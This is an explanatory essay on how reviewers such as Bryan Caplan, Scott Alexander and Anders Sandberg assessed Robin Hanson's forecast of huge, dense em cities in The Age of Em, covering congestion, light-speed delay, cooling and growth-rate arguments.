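# How critics judged Robin Hanson's forecast of em cities in The Age of Em

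## The 2016 forecast of em cities and how Hanson derived it

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who also has a master's degree in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which computer emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems", do almost all the work. He forecasts that most ems would live in a few huge, hot and very dense cities, built for computers and largely closed to humans. Few reviewers examined the cities themselves, but critics have questioned whether emulated minds would need cities, whether present-day social science can describe their society, and whether brain emulation will come before AI that people design or train rather than copy from a particular brain.

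### What an em is

To make an em, engineers would scan a particular human brain, record its cells and their connections, and build a computer model that processes signals the same way. A good enough model would behave as the original person would. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared this to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that lets the new machine run the software as the old one did, without understanding how the software works. Making an em likewise requires a good scan and good models of each type of brain cell, but not a full understanding of how the brain thinks.

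Ems differ from people mainly in that anyone with spare hardware can copy them. A copy starts with the same memories and habits, then diverges. Ems can also run at different speeds, and their hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed between a millionth and a million times human speed. The typical em in Hanson's scenario works at 1,000 times human speed. Such a "kilo-em" experiences 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, in one hour of clock time. Because copies are so cheap, competition drives nearly all wages down to near subsistence, within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Most ems do office work in virtual offices.

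Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and hard to redesign. He then applies standard results from economics, physics, computer engineering and other fields to one topic after another, and combines the answers into a detailed, self-consistent baseline scenario. He usually assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and he mostly describes the em economy after it has settled down, not the transition to it. The cities are part of this scenario, which Hanson considers worth analysing but does not claim will come true in every detail.

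### The congestion argument

Before the book, Hanson presented the idea on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in a post on the future of cities, and he gave a compact version in a June 2015 article, *Brain emulation economies*.

Hanson starts with human cities, where people and firms become more productive when they are near many others. Economists call these gains agglomeration benefits. By his figures, doubling a city's population raises output per person by about 10 percent and patents by 21 percent, while each person needs 11 percent less road and 9 percent less electrical cable. The larger city also has 12 percent more crime per person, 17 percent more AIDS cases and 34 percent more traffic congestion. The best size for a city balances these gains against the losses.

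In the farming era, the losses from larger towns outweighed the gains even at small sizes. Only about 75 percent as many people lived in towns of a given size as in towns half that size. At that ratio, cities of a million would hold about 6 percent as many people as villages of a thousand, which are ten doublings smaller. Industry then reduced the losses from crime, disease and transport, and the ratio rose to about one. In rich nations today, roughly equal numbers of people live in each size class, from towns of a few thousand up to the largest city the nation can fill. If the ratio rose above one, the population would concentrate in the largest cities. At an illustrative ratio of two, half of the population would live in the largest size class.

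Hanson thinks that ems could live in far larger cities than humans do. Well-designed computers can be very secure against theft, assault and disease, but he expects the larger benefit to come from reduced traffic, the problem that worsens fastest as human cities grow. When two ems in the same city meet in virtual reality, their brains stay where they are and only signals cross the city. An em that does need to move can usually travel as data down a communication line. Most ems would then live in a handful of cities, or even in one, and city and nation would merge into a few giant city-states.

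The figures in this argument all describe human cities. *Brain emulation economies* does not estimate how far congestion costs would fall for ems, or how much of the 10 percent gain would remain. Hanson is suitably cautious there, writing that more virtual meetings "could plausibly tip the balance toward much larger em cities". His chapter summary for the book gives the same conclusion without the word "plausibly". One of the first things his readers disputed was whether ems would still gain from being near each other when travel is so easy.

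Hanson also makes a looser argument from a historical trend. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in metropolitan regions of 100,000 to 10 million. Each figure is roughly the square of the one before, and squaring once more gives communities of about a trillion. This pattern has only three data points and no mechanism behind it, so the forecast depends mainly on the congestion argument.

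### Why kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres

Virtual meetings have a limit of their own, which is the speed of light. Hanson's rule is that ems can meet well when the signal delay between them is shorter than their reaction time, and for kilo-ems he puts the greatest distance at 15 kilometres. The following arithmetic is a reconstruction that yields his figure. Take a human reaction time of 0.1 seconds. A kilo-em reacts 1,000 times faster, in 0.1 milliseconds, and in that time light covers 30 kilometres. A signal has to go out and the reply has to come back, so the two kilo-ems can be 15 kilometres apart. In general

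d = cT / 2s

where d is the greatest distance, c the speed of light, T the human reaction time and s the em's speed as a multiple of human speed. An em at human speed could hold a natural conversation across 15,000 kilometres, which takes in most of the planet. For an em at a million times human speed the limit is 15 metres.

The result is accurate to within about a factor of two. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds would double the 15-kilometre distance. Signals in glass fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which would cut the 15 kilometres to 10, and delays in switching equipment would reduce it further. A round city in which no two kilo-ems are more than 15 kilometres apart would cover about 177 square kilometres, roughly the area of Washington, D.C.

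The limit also gives ems a reason to crowd together that human office workers do not have. A person can join a video call from another continent, but a kilo-em that far from its colleagues would experience a long pause after every remark. Moving physical things would seem even slower, since a 15-kilometre vehicle trip that takes a quarter of an hour would last more than ten subjective days for a kilo-em. Hanson concludes that ems would make most goods very close to where they use them and would have almost no interest in space travel.

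### Cooling and layout

So much computing in so small an area produces a great deal of heat. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, worked out how much of a city the cooling would take up. He expected that after about 2035 computers would increasingly depend on "reversible" designs, which save energy by rarely erasing information. In such hardware the energy per operation falls as the processor runs more slowly. Suppose a city runs N processors at speed s, with a price p for each processor and a price q for energy and cooling. The computing done is Ns, the total cost is pN + qNs², and the cost per unit of computing is

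C/V = p/s + qs

A city that runs its processors too slowly has to buy too many of them, while one that runs them too fast spends too much on energy. The cost is lowest where p = qs², at which point half of the budget goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling.

Hanson then goes from half of the spending to half of the space. He can imagine compact ways to generate and carry energy, such as thorium reactors and superconducting cables, but no good replacement for pushing cool fluid past hot equipment. The main expense is then the pipes and the room they occupy, so he concludes that pipes would fill roughly half the city's volume. This step is rougher than the algebra before it, because equal spending gives equal volume only if a dollar spent on pipes buys about as much space as a dollar spent on everything else.

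Hanson argues that heat need not cap the size of an em city. A city's volume grows with the cube of its width, while the surface through which coolant enters and leaves grows only with the square. He proposes a branching, fractal network of pipes, somewhat like an animal's blood vessels, in which the share of volume given to cooling rises with the logarithm of the city's volume. Each doubling of the city therefore adds the same fixed amount to that share. The city's economic value rises faster, in proportion to its activity raised to a power greater than one, so the gains from size grow faster than the cost of cooling. This requires large reservoirs of cool water or air nearby. For that reason, according to Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson places em cities near the sea and towards the poles, and suggests Norway for the first of them.

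In the book, the pipes may carry a slurry of ice into the city and near-boiling water out. The melting ice and wide temperature range let each litre remove more heat, but the hardware then also runs close to boiling point. The chapter *Infrastructure* adds that covers or domes might enclose whole districts, perhaps whole cities, to keep out dust, damp and vibration. Inside, the temperature, pressure and chemicals in the air could be toxic to people. Operators would keep people out of most places for their own safety, and the transport system would suit people badly anyway. A robot body that a kilo-em can control naturally is about a millimetre tall.

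Hanson expects space to cost most near the centre, so buildings there extend higher and deeper, and owners fill them with denser hardware even when it costs more per computation. Higher floors get lighter hardware because it needs less structural support. The centre also has the newest equipment, the ems whose tasks depend most on one another, and generally the faster ems, although the very fastest are often at the edges. Hanson expects ems to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, and cities may divide into districts accordingly. Auctions that let people bid on combinations of space and utilities could replace central zoning. The buildings are stacks of modular units, joined in a lattice so that they brace each other against the wind. They go up quickly, do not last long, and resist earthquakes less well than present buildings.

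### The one-month doubling time

Short-lived buildings make sense only in an economy that grows very fast. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, and his baseline is a month or less. He reaches this estimate in two ways.

One of Hanson's arguments for rapid growth in an em economy starts from factories. In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he explains that factories can already double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The economy grows far more slowly because the supply of workers does, and past some point each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few workers to run it. In an em economy, factories can make workers too, by making the computers on which ems run. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is a constant A times the capital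 stock K. Returns to capital don't diminish, so the economy grows about as fast as factories can reproduce. Raw materials and land would eventually run short, but Hanson thinks ems have enormous room to grow before then. This growth comes mainly from factories' ability to produce labour, and the speed at which ems think contributes little to it.

His other way is to extrapolate from history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product, the total value of what humanity produces, over two million years. The model he prefers, from a revision in 2000, has three human eras, each with steady exponential growth:

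| Era | Doubling time in the model |
|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The industrial figure is shorter than the fifteen years that economists observe because, in this model, the change from farming to industry is still under way. Each era grew roughly 140 to 250 times faster than the one before, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That range is less certain than it looks, because it depends on the choice of curve and comes from only three past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to human foraging. A simpler model in the same paper, which fits the data almost as well, gives possible doubling times of about two and a half weeks, five weeks, one year and four years. The factory argument is therefore important, since it gives a reason to prefer the shorter times.

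If the em economy doubles every month, it grows about 17 million times larger in two years. A tower that took two years to build would open in a very different economy from the one it was planned for, so Hanson expects fast modular construction, less durable equipment and more products that ems use once and discard.

The same history suggests how long the em era would last. In Hanson's preferred model, foraging and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings of world product, and the growth of animal brains before them lasted for about sixteen. At one doubling a month, that would take eight to sixteen months, and Hanson's round figure is a year or two. A kilo-em would experience this as one or two thousand years.

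The economy's doubling time also affects the size of the cities, because it affects how fast ems need to run. Hanson notes that ems slower than kilo-ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. An em at human speed would work through 480 doublings of the economy in a forty-year career, whereas a kilo-em would finish the same career in about two weeks. But ems much faster than kilo-ems could not meet freely across a city 15 kilometres wide. If the economy doubled every few years instead, slower ems could keep up with it while living much farther apart.

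### The two editions

Oxford University Press published the hardback in June 2016 and a revised paperback in June 2018, with 18 percent more text and 42 percent more citations. According to the book's website, the paperback has four new sections, but in *Age of Em Paperback*, the blog post announcing it, Hanson lists five as the only new ones: "Anthropomorphize", "Motivation", "Slavery", "Foom" and "After Ems". None of them is about cities. He may have reworded the existing city sections, since the list covers only additions, but he announced no change to the forecast.

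## First objections: would emulated minds need large cities?

Readers of Hanson's early blog post on the future of cities objected that cities exist largely because people find it hard to reach one another, whereas ems could meet over a communication line. One reader argued that easy communication should therefore spread ems out, and that they might not need cities at all. Another expected ems to live in a few data centres, with little else in the physical world but power plants and mines. Both readers could dispute the city forecast without rejecting the wider em scenario.

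Hanson replied that communication is a form of transport, so ems have a reason to cluster as long as reaching someone nearby is cheaper or faster. He also replied that tightly clustered data centres are cities. The reader who argued for dispersal had already allowed for the first reply, saying that light-speed delay would pull very fast ems back together. A third reader expected a parallel with high-frequency traders, who keep moving their computers closer to the stock exchange to save tiny amounts of time.

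The reply about data centres is partly a matter of definition, and it doesn't settle whether the clusters would be few and enormous or many and scattered. Another reader pointed out that companies like Google build data centres where power and cooling are cheap, such as near dams or in Iceland. Because such sites are far apart, ems would concentrate in a few large cities only if avoiding communication delays mattered more than these savings. It might for kilo-ems, but it almost certainly would not for ems at human speed, who could converse across most of the planet.

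### Caplan on pages 189 and 216

In his June 2016 post *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, commented line by line on five randomly chosen pages of the book. Two of those pages deal with cities.

On page 189 Hanson suggests that stronger urban concentration would help ems to innovate. Caplan answered that it is unclear what urban concentration would mean for ems. For humans it means having many people within easy reach, but for ems physical closeness and ease of contact do not always go together. One possible definition, based on Hanson's rule about signal delay, is that an em's city consists of everyone it can meet without a noticeable lag. Two human-speed ems on different continents would then share a city, but two ems running at a million times human speed would not if their computers were 100 metres apart.

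In response to the congestion argument on page 216, Caplan raised two objections to Hanson's forecast of larger cities. Telecommuting had done little to enlarge human cities, so he saw no reason to expect virtual meetings to enlarge em cities. He also asked whether being virtual would remove most of the social reasons to live near others.

Telecommuting is a weak test of Hanson's argument because a video call is a poor substitute for a face-to-face meeting. A Scientific American essay from about 2011 argued that virtual meetings cannot replace in-person social cues, such as a confused expression. Ems in good virtual reality would presumably get those cues, but better virtual meetings don't obviously favour larger cities. A person who works just as well by video can move to the countryside, and only signal delay would stop kilo-ems from doing the same.

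Caplan also asked why computer viruses would not trouble ems as germs trouble people. The question is fair, because Hanson had listed lower crime and disease among the reasons em cities could grow. But it bears less on city size than it seems to. Human diseases spread more easily in crowds, whereas malware spreads over networks almost regardless of distance, so ems would gain little protection by scattering.

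Caplan doubted Hanson's suggestion that cities and nations would merge. He thought ems might produce free-trade zones but not national mergers, especially in an era lasting only a couple of years. Two years is short for human governments but not for kilo-ems, so the objection is strongest if humans stay in charge of politics, as Caplan expects. Hanson had already allowed for some political limits. In his blog post, he suggested that neighbouring nations might be holding back the largest cities because they are reluctant to lose activity to them, and he agreed with a reader that immigration barriers could reduce city size.

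Hanson's direct answer on cities was brief. In Caplan's view, people would copy only unusually docile workers. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* (2016) that many of his results do not depend on how "robot-like" ems are, including the effect of traffic congestion on city size and the effect of mind speed on delays in virtual reality. The reply is sound on that point, since a docile em has the same reaction time as a rebellious one. But it doesn't answer Caplan's questions about telecommuting and the social reasons for living close together, which don't depend on docility either. *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson's summary of the dispute, discusses growth, docility and slavery but gives no specific answer on cities.

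### What would ems gain from being close?

The most direct challenge to Hanson's em cities came from an unnamed economist in an Amazon customer review of the book, dated 13 June 2016. The reviewer objected that Hanson predicts mega-cities because the gains from size outgrow the cost of cooling, but never explains what produces those gains in human cities or whether ems would have them too. The reviewer added that faster interactions "seem to matter little for reasonably large areas". A commenter soon relayed the objection on Hanson's blog.

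In McKinsey's *What's the future for cities in the postpandemic world?*, the urban economist Edward Glaeser attributes the gains to learning from the people around us, better labour markets and better product markets. The first two explanations look weaker for ems. An employer can copy a trained em instead of waiting for skills to spread between workers, and can receive a suitable worker from anywhere as data, so a large local pool of workers matters less. New ideas would still have to pass between different ems.

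Product markets could matter more, because moving goods takes so much of a kilo-em's subjective time. Hanson told a reader on Econlib that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to survive, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication. Their makers would benefit from having suppliers close by. But another reviewer on the Amazon page argued in October 2016 that power and cooling could put a much lower limit on the size of em cities, because they depend on physical processes that very fast ems might be unable to speed up, even with thousands of times more labour.

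A toy model, which neither Hanson nor his critics used, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that the net benefit per head of living in a city of N million is

B = b ln N − cN

where b measures the strength of agglomeration benefits and c the strength of congestion costs, both as shares of output. Each doubling of the city adds the same amount to the benefits, while the costs rise in proportion to size. The net benefit is greatest where one more resident adds as much benefit as cost, so that b/N = c. The best size is therefore

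N = b/c

With b = 0.05 and c = 0.005, the best size is 10 million. If virtual meetings cut c to a tenth of that value, the best size rises to 100 million, which is a simplified version of Hanson's argument. But if easy virtual contact also cuts b to a tenth, the best size goes back to 10 million. Lower congestion costs lead to larger cities only if agglomeration benefits fall by a smaller proportion.

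City size would also matter much less in that last case. With the original values, moving from a city of 10 million to one of a million lowers each resident's output by about 7 percent. With both values cut to a tenth, the loss is 0.7 percent, and slightly cheaper power or cold water could make up for it. Ems might then scatter among good sites for data centres, as Hanson's early reader suggested.

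For fast ems, signal delay could keep b high. Two kilo-ems in cities 1,000 kilometres apart would wait nearly seven subjective seconds for each reply, even if signals travelled at the full speed of light. This would make conversation painful, so they would get most of the benefit of live contact from ems in their own city. Two ems at human speed would wait only seven milliseconds, and could get the same benefit at any distance. The Amazon economist's remark about faster interactions is therefore reasonable for slow ems, but not for kilo-ems more than about 15 kilometres apart. But delay makes sharing a city more useful only for live conversation. A seven-second wait for a document would not matter, and it is unclear how much em work would need live conversation.

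Recent research on human cities suggests that city size may raise productivity less than Hanson's figures imply. In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, Turner and Weil (2025) asked how much poorer the United States would have been if no city had exceeded one million people since 1900. They applied earlier estimates of the effects of city size to data on 275 metropolitan areas, counting both lower productivity and slower invention. They found that output in 2010 would have been only 8 percent lower, although 58 percent of Americans lived in cities above the cap. In their preferred estimate, doubling a city's size raises output per person by about 3 percent, compared with Hanson's 10 percent. Over ten doublings, that would raise output per person by about 32 percent, compared with about 160 percent for Hanson's figure. The highest estimate they list is close to Hanson's, but it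 does not correct for productive people moving to large cities. Turner and Weil also cite evidence that face-to-face contact matters for patent citations and that the benefits of nearness in knowledge-intensive work fade quickly with distance. All this evidence comes from humans, and ems' virtual meetings might be as good as meeting in person. The calculation also concerns limits on existing cities, not growth far beyond them.

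### How fast em cities could grow

Caplan objected much more strongly to the growth rate than to the cities. In his main review on Econlib, he said Hanson's "single craziest claim" was that the world economy could double every month or faster. A few days later, in a short summary for Econlib (2016), he wrote that the economy would never double even in a year. This objection applies to the whole scenario, but it affects the cities because Hanson's growth rate determines both how quickly ems build and how fast they need to think.

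Caplan quoted one of the book's arguments, about 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Caplan granted that this has "superficial appeal", but he thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth in practice. Zoning alone might be enough to slow it. Even the most favourable governments regulate heavily, especially when a technology threatens those in power. Natural resources and good locations could run short, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual speed. He gave almost no weight to Hanson's other argument, the extrapolation from past jumps in growth.

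Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have used the same reasoning to rule out farming and industry. Obstacles probably did delay those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He expects regulation and other obstacles to delay the em economy too, and he says the book is mainly about what happens afterwards. A city or nation would have a strong reason to remove the obstacles, because doing so might let it quickly dominate the world.

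Caplan, unpersuaded, replied to Hanson that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since faster change runs into more of them. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous even if ems did arrive, and he predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him, though he had not surveyed them. Hanson's precedents show that growth rates can jump, but not that the next jump would cut the doubling time to a month. Caplan lists plausible obstacles without estimating how much any of them would slow growth. In the comments on Econlib, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed him on this, asking which part of the infrastructure could not double in a year, however much technology improved.

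Zoning and location are especially serious obstacles for an em city because it has to fit an enormous amount of construction into one small area, where a single hostile government could block it. But Hanson's forecast requires only one willing government, while an economy spread over many countries would need the consent of many.

Caplan wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. At that doubled rate, the economy would take about seven and a half years to double, and it would grow by only about 20 percent in the two years Hanson allows for the em era. If the era still lasted eight to sixteen doublings, it would take 60 to 120 years, so slow growth might delay the cities without preventing them.

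Slower growth would do more damage to the argument from signal delay. A doubling time of seven and a half years is 90 times as long as a month, so an em could run 90 times slower than a kilo-em, at about 11 times human speed, and fit its career into the same fraction of a doubling. By Hanson's rule, it could converse comfortably across 1,350 kilometres, which is farther than from New York to Chicago. Delay would no longer force ems into one dense city unless they had some other reason to run faster, such as competition to finish projects first.

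### Hanson's answers in 2017

Most other reviewers did not dispute the city forecast. Hanson collected the early reviews in *Age of Em Criticism*, and none of the objections he lists is about cities. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who disputed other parts of the book in a long review, described the city forecast without challenging it. He presented giant, very dense cities of prefabricated parts as the only thing that could keep up with the fast-growing em population.

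In 2017, *Cryonics*, the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, published a twelve-question interview with Hanson about em cities. The first question was why ems would cluster, and Hanson repeated the congestion argument. That argument doesn't show whether ems would gain as much from being near one another as people do.

He thought the first em cities would need to be near rich humans, their main customers and suppliers, and under governments that let them do things fast and differently. Cold water would matter more later, but cities are hard to move, so they would probably stay close to where they first succeeded. New York, London and Tokyo would probably not become important em cities unless they let high rents and toxic conditions drive out their human residents.

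In the same issue, the science-fiction writer David Brin asked why ems would not build in space, where he expected more resources and more efficient cooling. The need for human customers is one reason to start on Earth. Cooling may be another, because a city in a vacuum has no air or water to carry away its heat and must radiate all of it.

Hanson is less sure how tall em cities would be. He thinks ems could engineer very tall cities but might not be able to build them fast enough when the economy doubles every month. Some activities would stay outside the cities. Mining has to happen where the minerals are, and services for humans where the humans live. Long simulations that rarely exchange data with other computers would also run elsewhere, because cooling costs more in a city. Hanson thus concedes part of the case for dispersal, at least for work that needs little contact.

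The interviewer also asked about terrorism. Hanson described em cities as whole continents packed into a few tens of kilometres, which makes them very vulnerable to nuclear weapons. He expects strict security against smuggled bombs and missiles. Virtual meetings do not reduce this risk, which grows with the share of the economy that one city holds.

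## The dispute of 2016 to 2018 over extrapolating from social science

Hanson derived the city forecast, like hundreds of others, by applying present-day theory to a world of ems. Most reviewers who disagreed with him between 2016 and 2018 disputed that method or his picture of how ems would behave. Some of their objections would undermine the whole scenario, including the city forecast, but others barely affect that forecast.

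### What Hanson claimed for his method

In *Introduction*, Hanson says that most people who had written about the social consequences of emulation either described a heaven or a hell or tried to invent new social sciences. He wanted to apply the standard academic consensus instead. He tried not to be creative or contrarian, apart from asking an unusual question in unusual detail, and he called the results "educated and often weak guesses".

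The futurist and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's estimates of his own confidence. Hanson gives his exact scenario a chance of much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 percent of possible futures if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent without that condition.

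If the analysis were useless whenever its assumptions failed, these two figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. This inference is rough because both figures are minimums. Neither figure is the probability that giant cities will exist, because the analysis could be useful in a future with ems but no giant cities.

### The record of past forecasts

Hanson defends long-range forecasting by citing earlier successes, including cost trends for batteries and solar cells, a collection of a thousand dated technology forecasts, and a 1967 book about the year 2000 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Alexander objected that almost all of these forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most were simple numerical estimates. The one example comparable in scope to Hanson's book was a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later.

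Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures across the world and telephones that can call anywhere. But he also expected peas as large as beets, an alphabet without C, X or Q, and the extinction of all wild animals and insects. He also wrongly predicted that all traffic in cities would move underground and that suburbs would spread until building city blocks was illegal.

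This is one reader's marking of one article, and Watkins, unlike Hanson, did not derive his predictions from economic theory. But the check removes Hanson's only example of a successful social forecast made a century ahead. Alexander also thought the two men reasoned in a similar way. Watkins expected English to drop three letters because they were inefficient, and Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards the most efficient institutions.

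### Detail and probability

Sandberg pointed out that adding details to any scenario makes it more persuasive but less probable, because all of them have to be right. People who judge the more detailed story to be more likely commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If ten independent claims each have a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 35 percent. With a hundred such claims, it is about 1 in 38,000.

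The city forecast requires that ems gain from being near one another, that cheaper travel outweigh any fall in those gains, that the economy grow fast enough to need fast ems, and that some government allow the construction. If these four conditions were independent and each had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be 41 percent.

Futurists who write scenarios usually answer critics by saying that they offer several, and that readers should use the whole set to see the range of possibilities. Hanson can't give that answer, because he describes only one scenario in detail. Sandberg instead defended the baseline scenario as a vivid example from somewhere in the middle of the possibilities. He suggested varying its assumptions to find the smallest changes that would transform the outcome.

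The city forecast is much more sensitive to the rate of economic growth than to ems' personality or religion. Slower growth would let slower ems keep up and live farther apart, but signal delay would be the same if ems were shyer or more religious.

### Does present-day social science apply to ems?

Sandberg also warned that knowing a field does not make someone good at forecasting its future. He thought economists might have little to say about an em world except where they have found reliable universal rules. Hanson believes there are more such rules than outsiders realise, but Sandberg was unsure whether there are enough.

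The physicist Richard Jones was more sceptical. In the extracts in Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism*, he doubted that anyone understands human nature and societies well enough to predict what posthuman ones would be like. He noted that Hanson often declines to make a firm prediction, which he thought even-handed but awkward for someone who claims that theory can predict so much. He also questioned Hanson's claims about foragers' values, because few forager societies survived into historical times and anthropologists recorded those through their own biases.

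Hanson replied that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on Jones's general scepticism. He said that economists think economics applies to past and distant societies with different technology, and that anthropologists think they can understand the cultures they visit. But all those societies were human, and none could copy a trained worker, so the experts' confidence is better evidence that their theories apply to societies with new tools than to societies with new kinds of worker.

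Steven Poole, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, argued that no one can study the future, because it either does not exist yet or is out of reach. Hanson replied in *Guardian on Age of Em* that people build theories from data about the past and present to infer things where they have no data. This is a good answer to Poole's general point, but it does not show which theories still work for ems.

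The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, described the book as a bet that much of social science is as universal as some concepts in physics. He wanted researchers to work out which features of society would appear in any complex group of agents and which come from the limitations of creatures that evolved on Earth. Hanson's city forecast draws on both kinds of features. Signal delay and waste heat would constrain any minds that run on computers, but the productivity gains in human cities may depend on human limitations, such as slow learning.

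Musgrave also thought Hanson had been selective about which social science he used. Theories of failed bargaining and coordination are standard too, and they suggest that ems might fight over status, loyalty and property. Hanson describes em wars in only two and a half pages. If wars were common, ems might create strong central governments to wage them, and Hanson would then need a theory of the state as well as one of markets.

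In Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell accepted that social science can identify the forces that limit possible futures, but doubted that it can make specific predictions. He thought Hanson relied too heavily on the idea that competition quickly leads societies to efficient outcomes. Farrell argued that firms grow more alike, but that politics and people's preference for others like themselves may explain this at least as well as efficiency does.

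Farrell's objection also applies to cities, though he did not discuss them. Even if the most efficient em city were enormous, landowners and officials might never let one grow that large.

### Would ems behave like people?

Because ems are copies of people, Hanson infers much about them from human behaviour. Caplan thought this inference failed because employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. In his main review on Econlib, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, by which he meant humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

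Caplan later set out his reasoning in steps, the first of which Hanson reproduces in *Caplan Debate Status*. Most humans would not regard ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would also decide at first which brains to copy and what conditions the copies would wake up in. Caplan (2016) then argued that, law and morality aside, owners' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. An owner who sets a target too high punishes workers who could never have met it. The owner of an em could avoid this by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death, and recording what they achieve. Every other copy would then have to do as well or suffer. Caplan added in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile ems would be the most profitable, because their owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them.

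In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and that none came close to claiming that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. In an earlier exchange, he had argued that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan answered that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex work quickly under threat of death. One case is not much evidence, but studies of workers who can quit are also a poor guide to those who cannot.

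Hanson then read about slavery and still found no reason to expect ems to lack human-like personalities. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen objected that some statements in Hanson's summary of the research on slavery were wrong. Hansen took no position on ems, so his corrections weaken Hanson's evidence but don't support Caplan's conclusion.

Poole made the opposite objection, that ems would be too much like ordinary people for Hanson's scenario to work. He would regard an offer to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder. The first ems would have human minds, so they might feel the same way and refuse the casual copying and deletion that Hanson describes. Hanson replied that a few willing people out of billions would be enough to fill the em world. This reply depends on the same selection that Caplan uses against Hanson. If a few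 unusual volunteers supply nearly all the ems, evidence about average humans becomes a less reliable guide to em society.

Hanson's main defence remains that most of his forecasts do not depend on personality, though he claims this only for personalities within the usual human range. His examples in *My Questions For Bryan* include the effect of congestion on city sizes, low wages, the length of careers and easier training.

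Alexander expected ems to leave that range. Hanson allows for small "tweaks" to em minds, similar to the effects of psychiatric drugs, and Alexander thought employers would take these much further. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects and a backup copy in case the mind broke down. Researchers could test each change on thousands of copies. An employer who controlled an em's reward centre could make it want only to finish its task. If 99 percent of people found this horrifying, employers could copy the other 1 percent. Alexander concluded that ems would end up as effectively inhuman parts of an economic machine.

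In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is at work. He argued that breaks raise productivity even in well-motivated workers, and that a wandering mind can notice problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who build relationships and attend to office politics often do better than those who only carry out tasks, and love and sex can help maintain those relationships. He offered no assurances about the long term, but he could not see how thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era.

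A reader answered Hanson that a company would have no reason to refuse an em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing power. Copies of that em could take over a whole industry, so research into such changes would be very profitable. Kilo-em researchers would also have many subjective centuries to do it. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing for the beginning of the era than for the end.

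Heavily altered ems would affect the cities more than docile ones would, because a docile em still needs to talk to its colleagues without long delays. An em that performs one narrow task and never converses could run wherever power and cooling are cheapest. If most ems became like that, they would have much less reason to crowd into cities, though Alexander did not draw this conclusion himself.

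### Scoring the forecasts

Hanson objected that a critic can easily find a few mistakes among hundreds of forecasts. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he proposed a way to judge them all together. A critic would accept the em scenario, whether or not it is likely or desirable, and judge how well each forecast agrees with simple, widely accepted theory. The critic would then imagine giving the same forecasting task to a large random sample of tenured social science professors. Hanson wanted to know where he would rank among them, first for accuracy and then for the number of forecasts.

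Caplan (2016) ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile of professors for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for quantity. He thought that at least 90 percent of the details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and treated the copies as slaves. He also rejected the standard itself because, in his view, everything depends on which people get copied, and no standard academic theory covers that.

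Hanson then challenged Caplan on Twitter to pick five pages at random. Caplan restricted the draw to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator gave him pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan wrote that he was not quite sure how to score them, but he lowered his estimate of how much was wrong from 90 to 80 percent.

Caplan responds to 23 passages from these pages. By a rough count, he accepts six, three of them only as "very vague, but ok", and disputes fifteen. Ten of the fifteen objections depend on his view that ems would be docile or that humans would stay in control. A reader who rejects that view would reject most of the ten, so they are not ten independent objections. Three of the other five concern urban concentration, computer viruses and telecommuting. The city forecast is therefore one of the few parts of the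 sample that Caplan disputes mostly for other reasons.

Five pages are also a very small sample. If each page were counted as right or wrong, four wrong pages out of five would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 28 to 99 percent for the true error rate. Treating the 23 passages as separate results would narrow the range, but passages on the same page usually share a topic and its assumptions. One of the two people in the dispute also did all the scoring, and a larger sample would not fix that.

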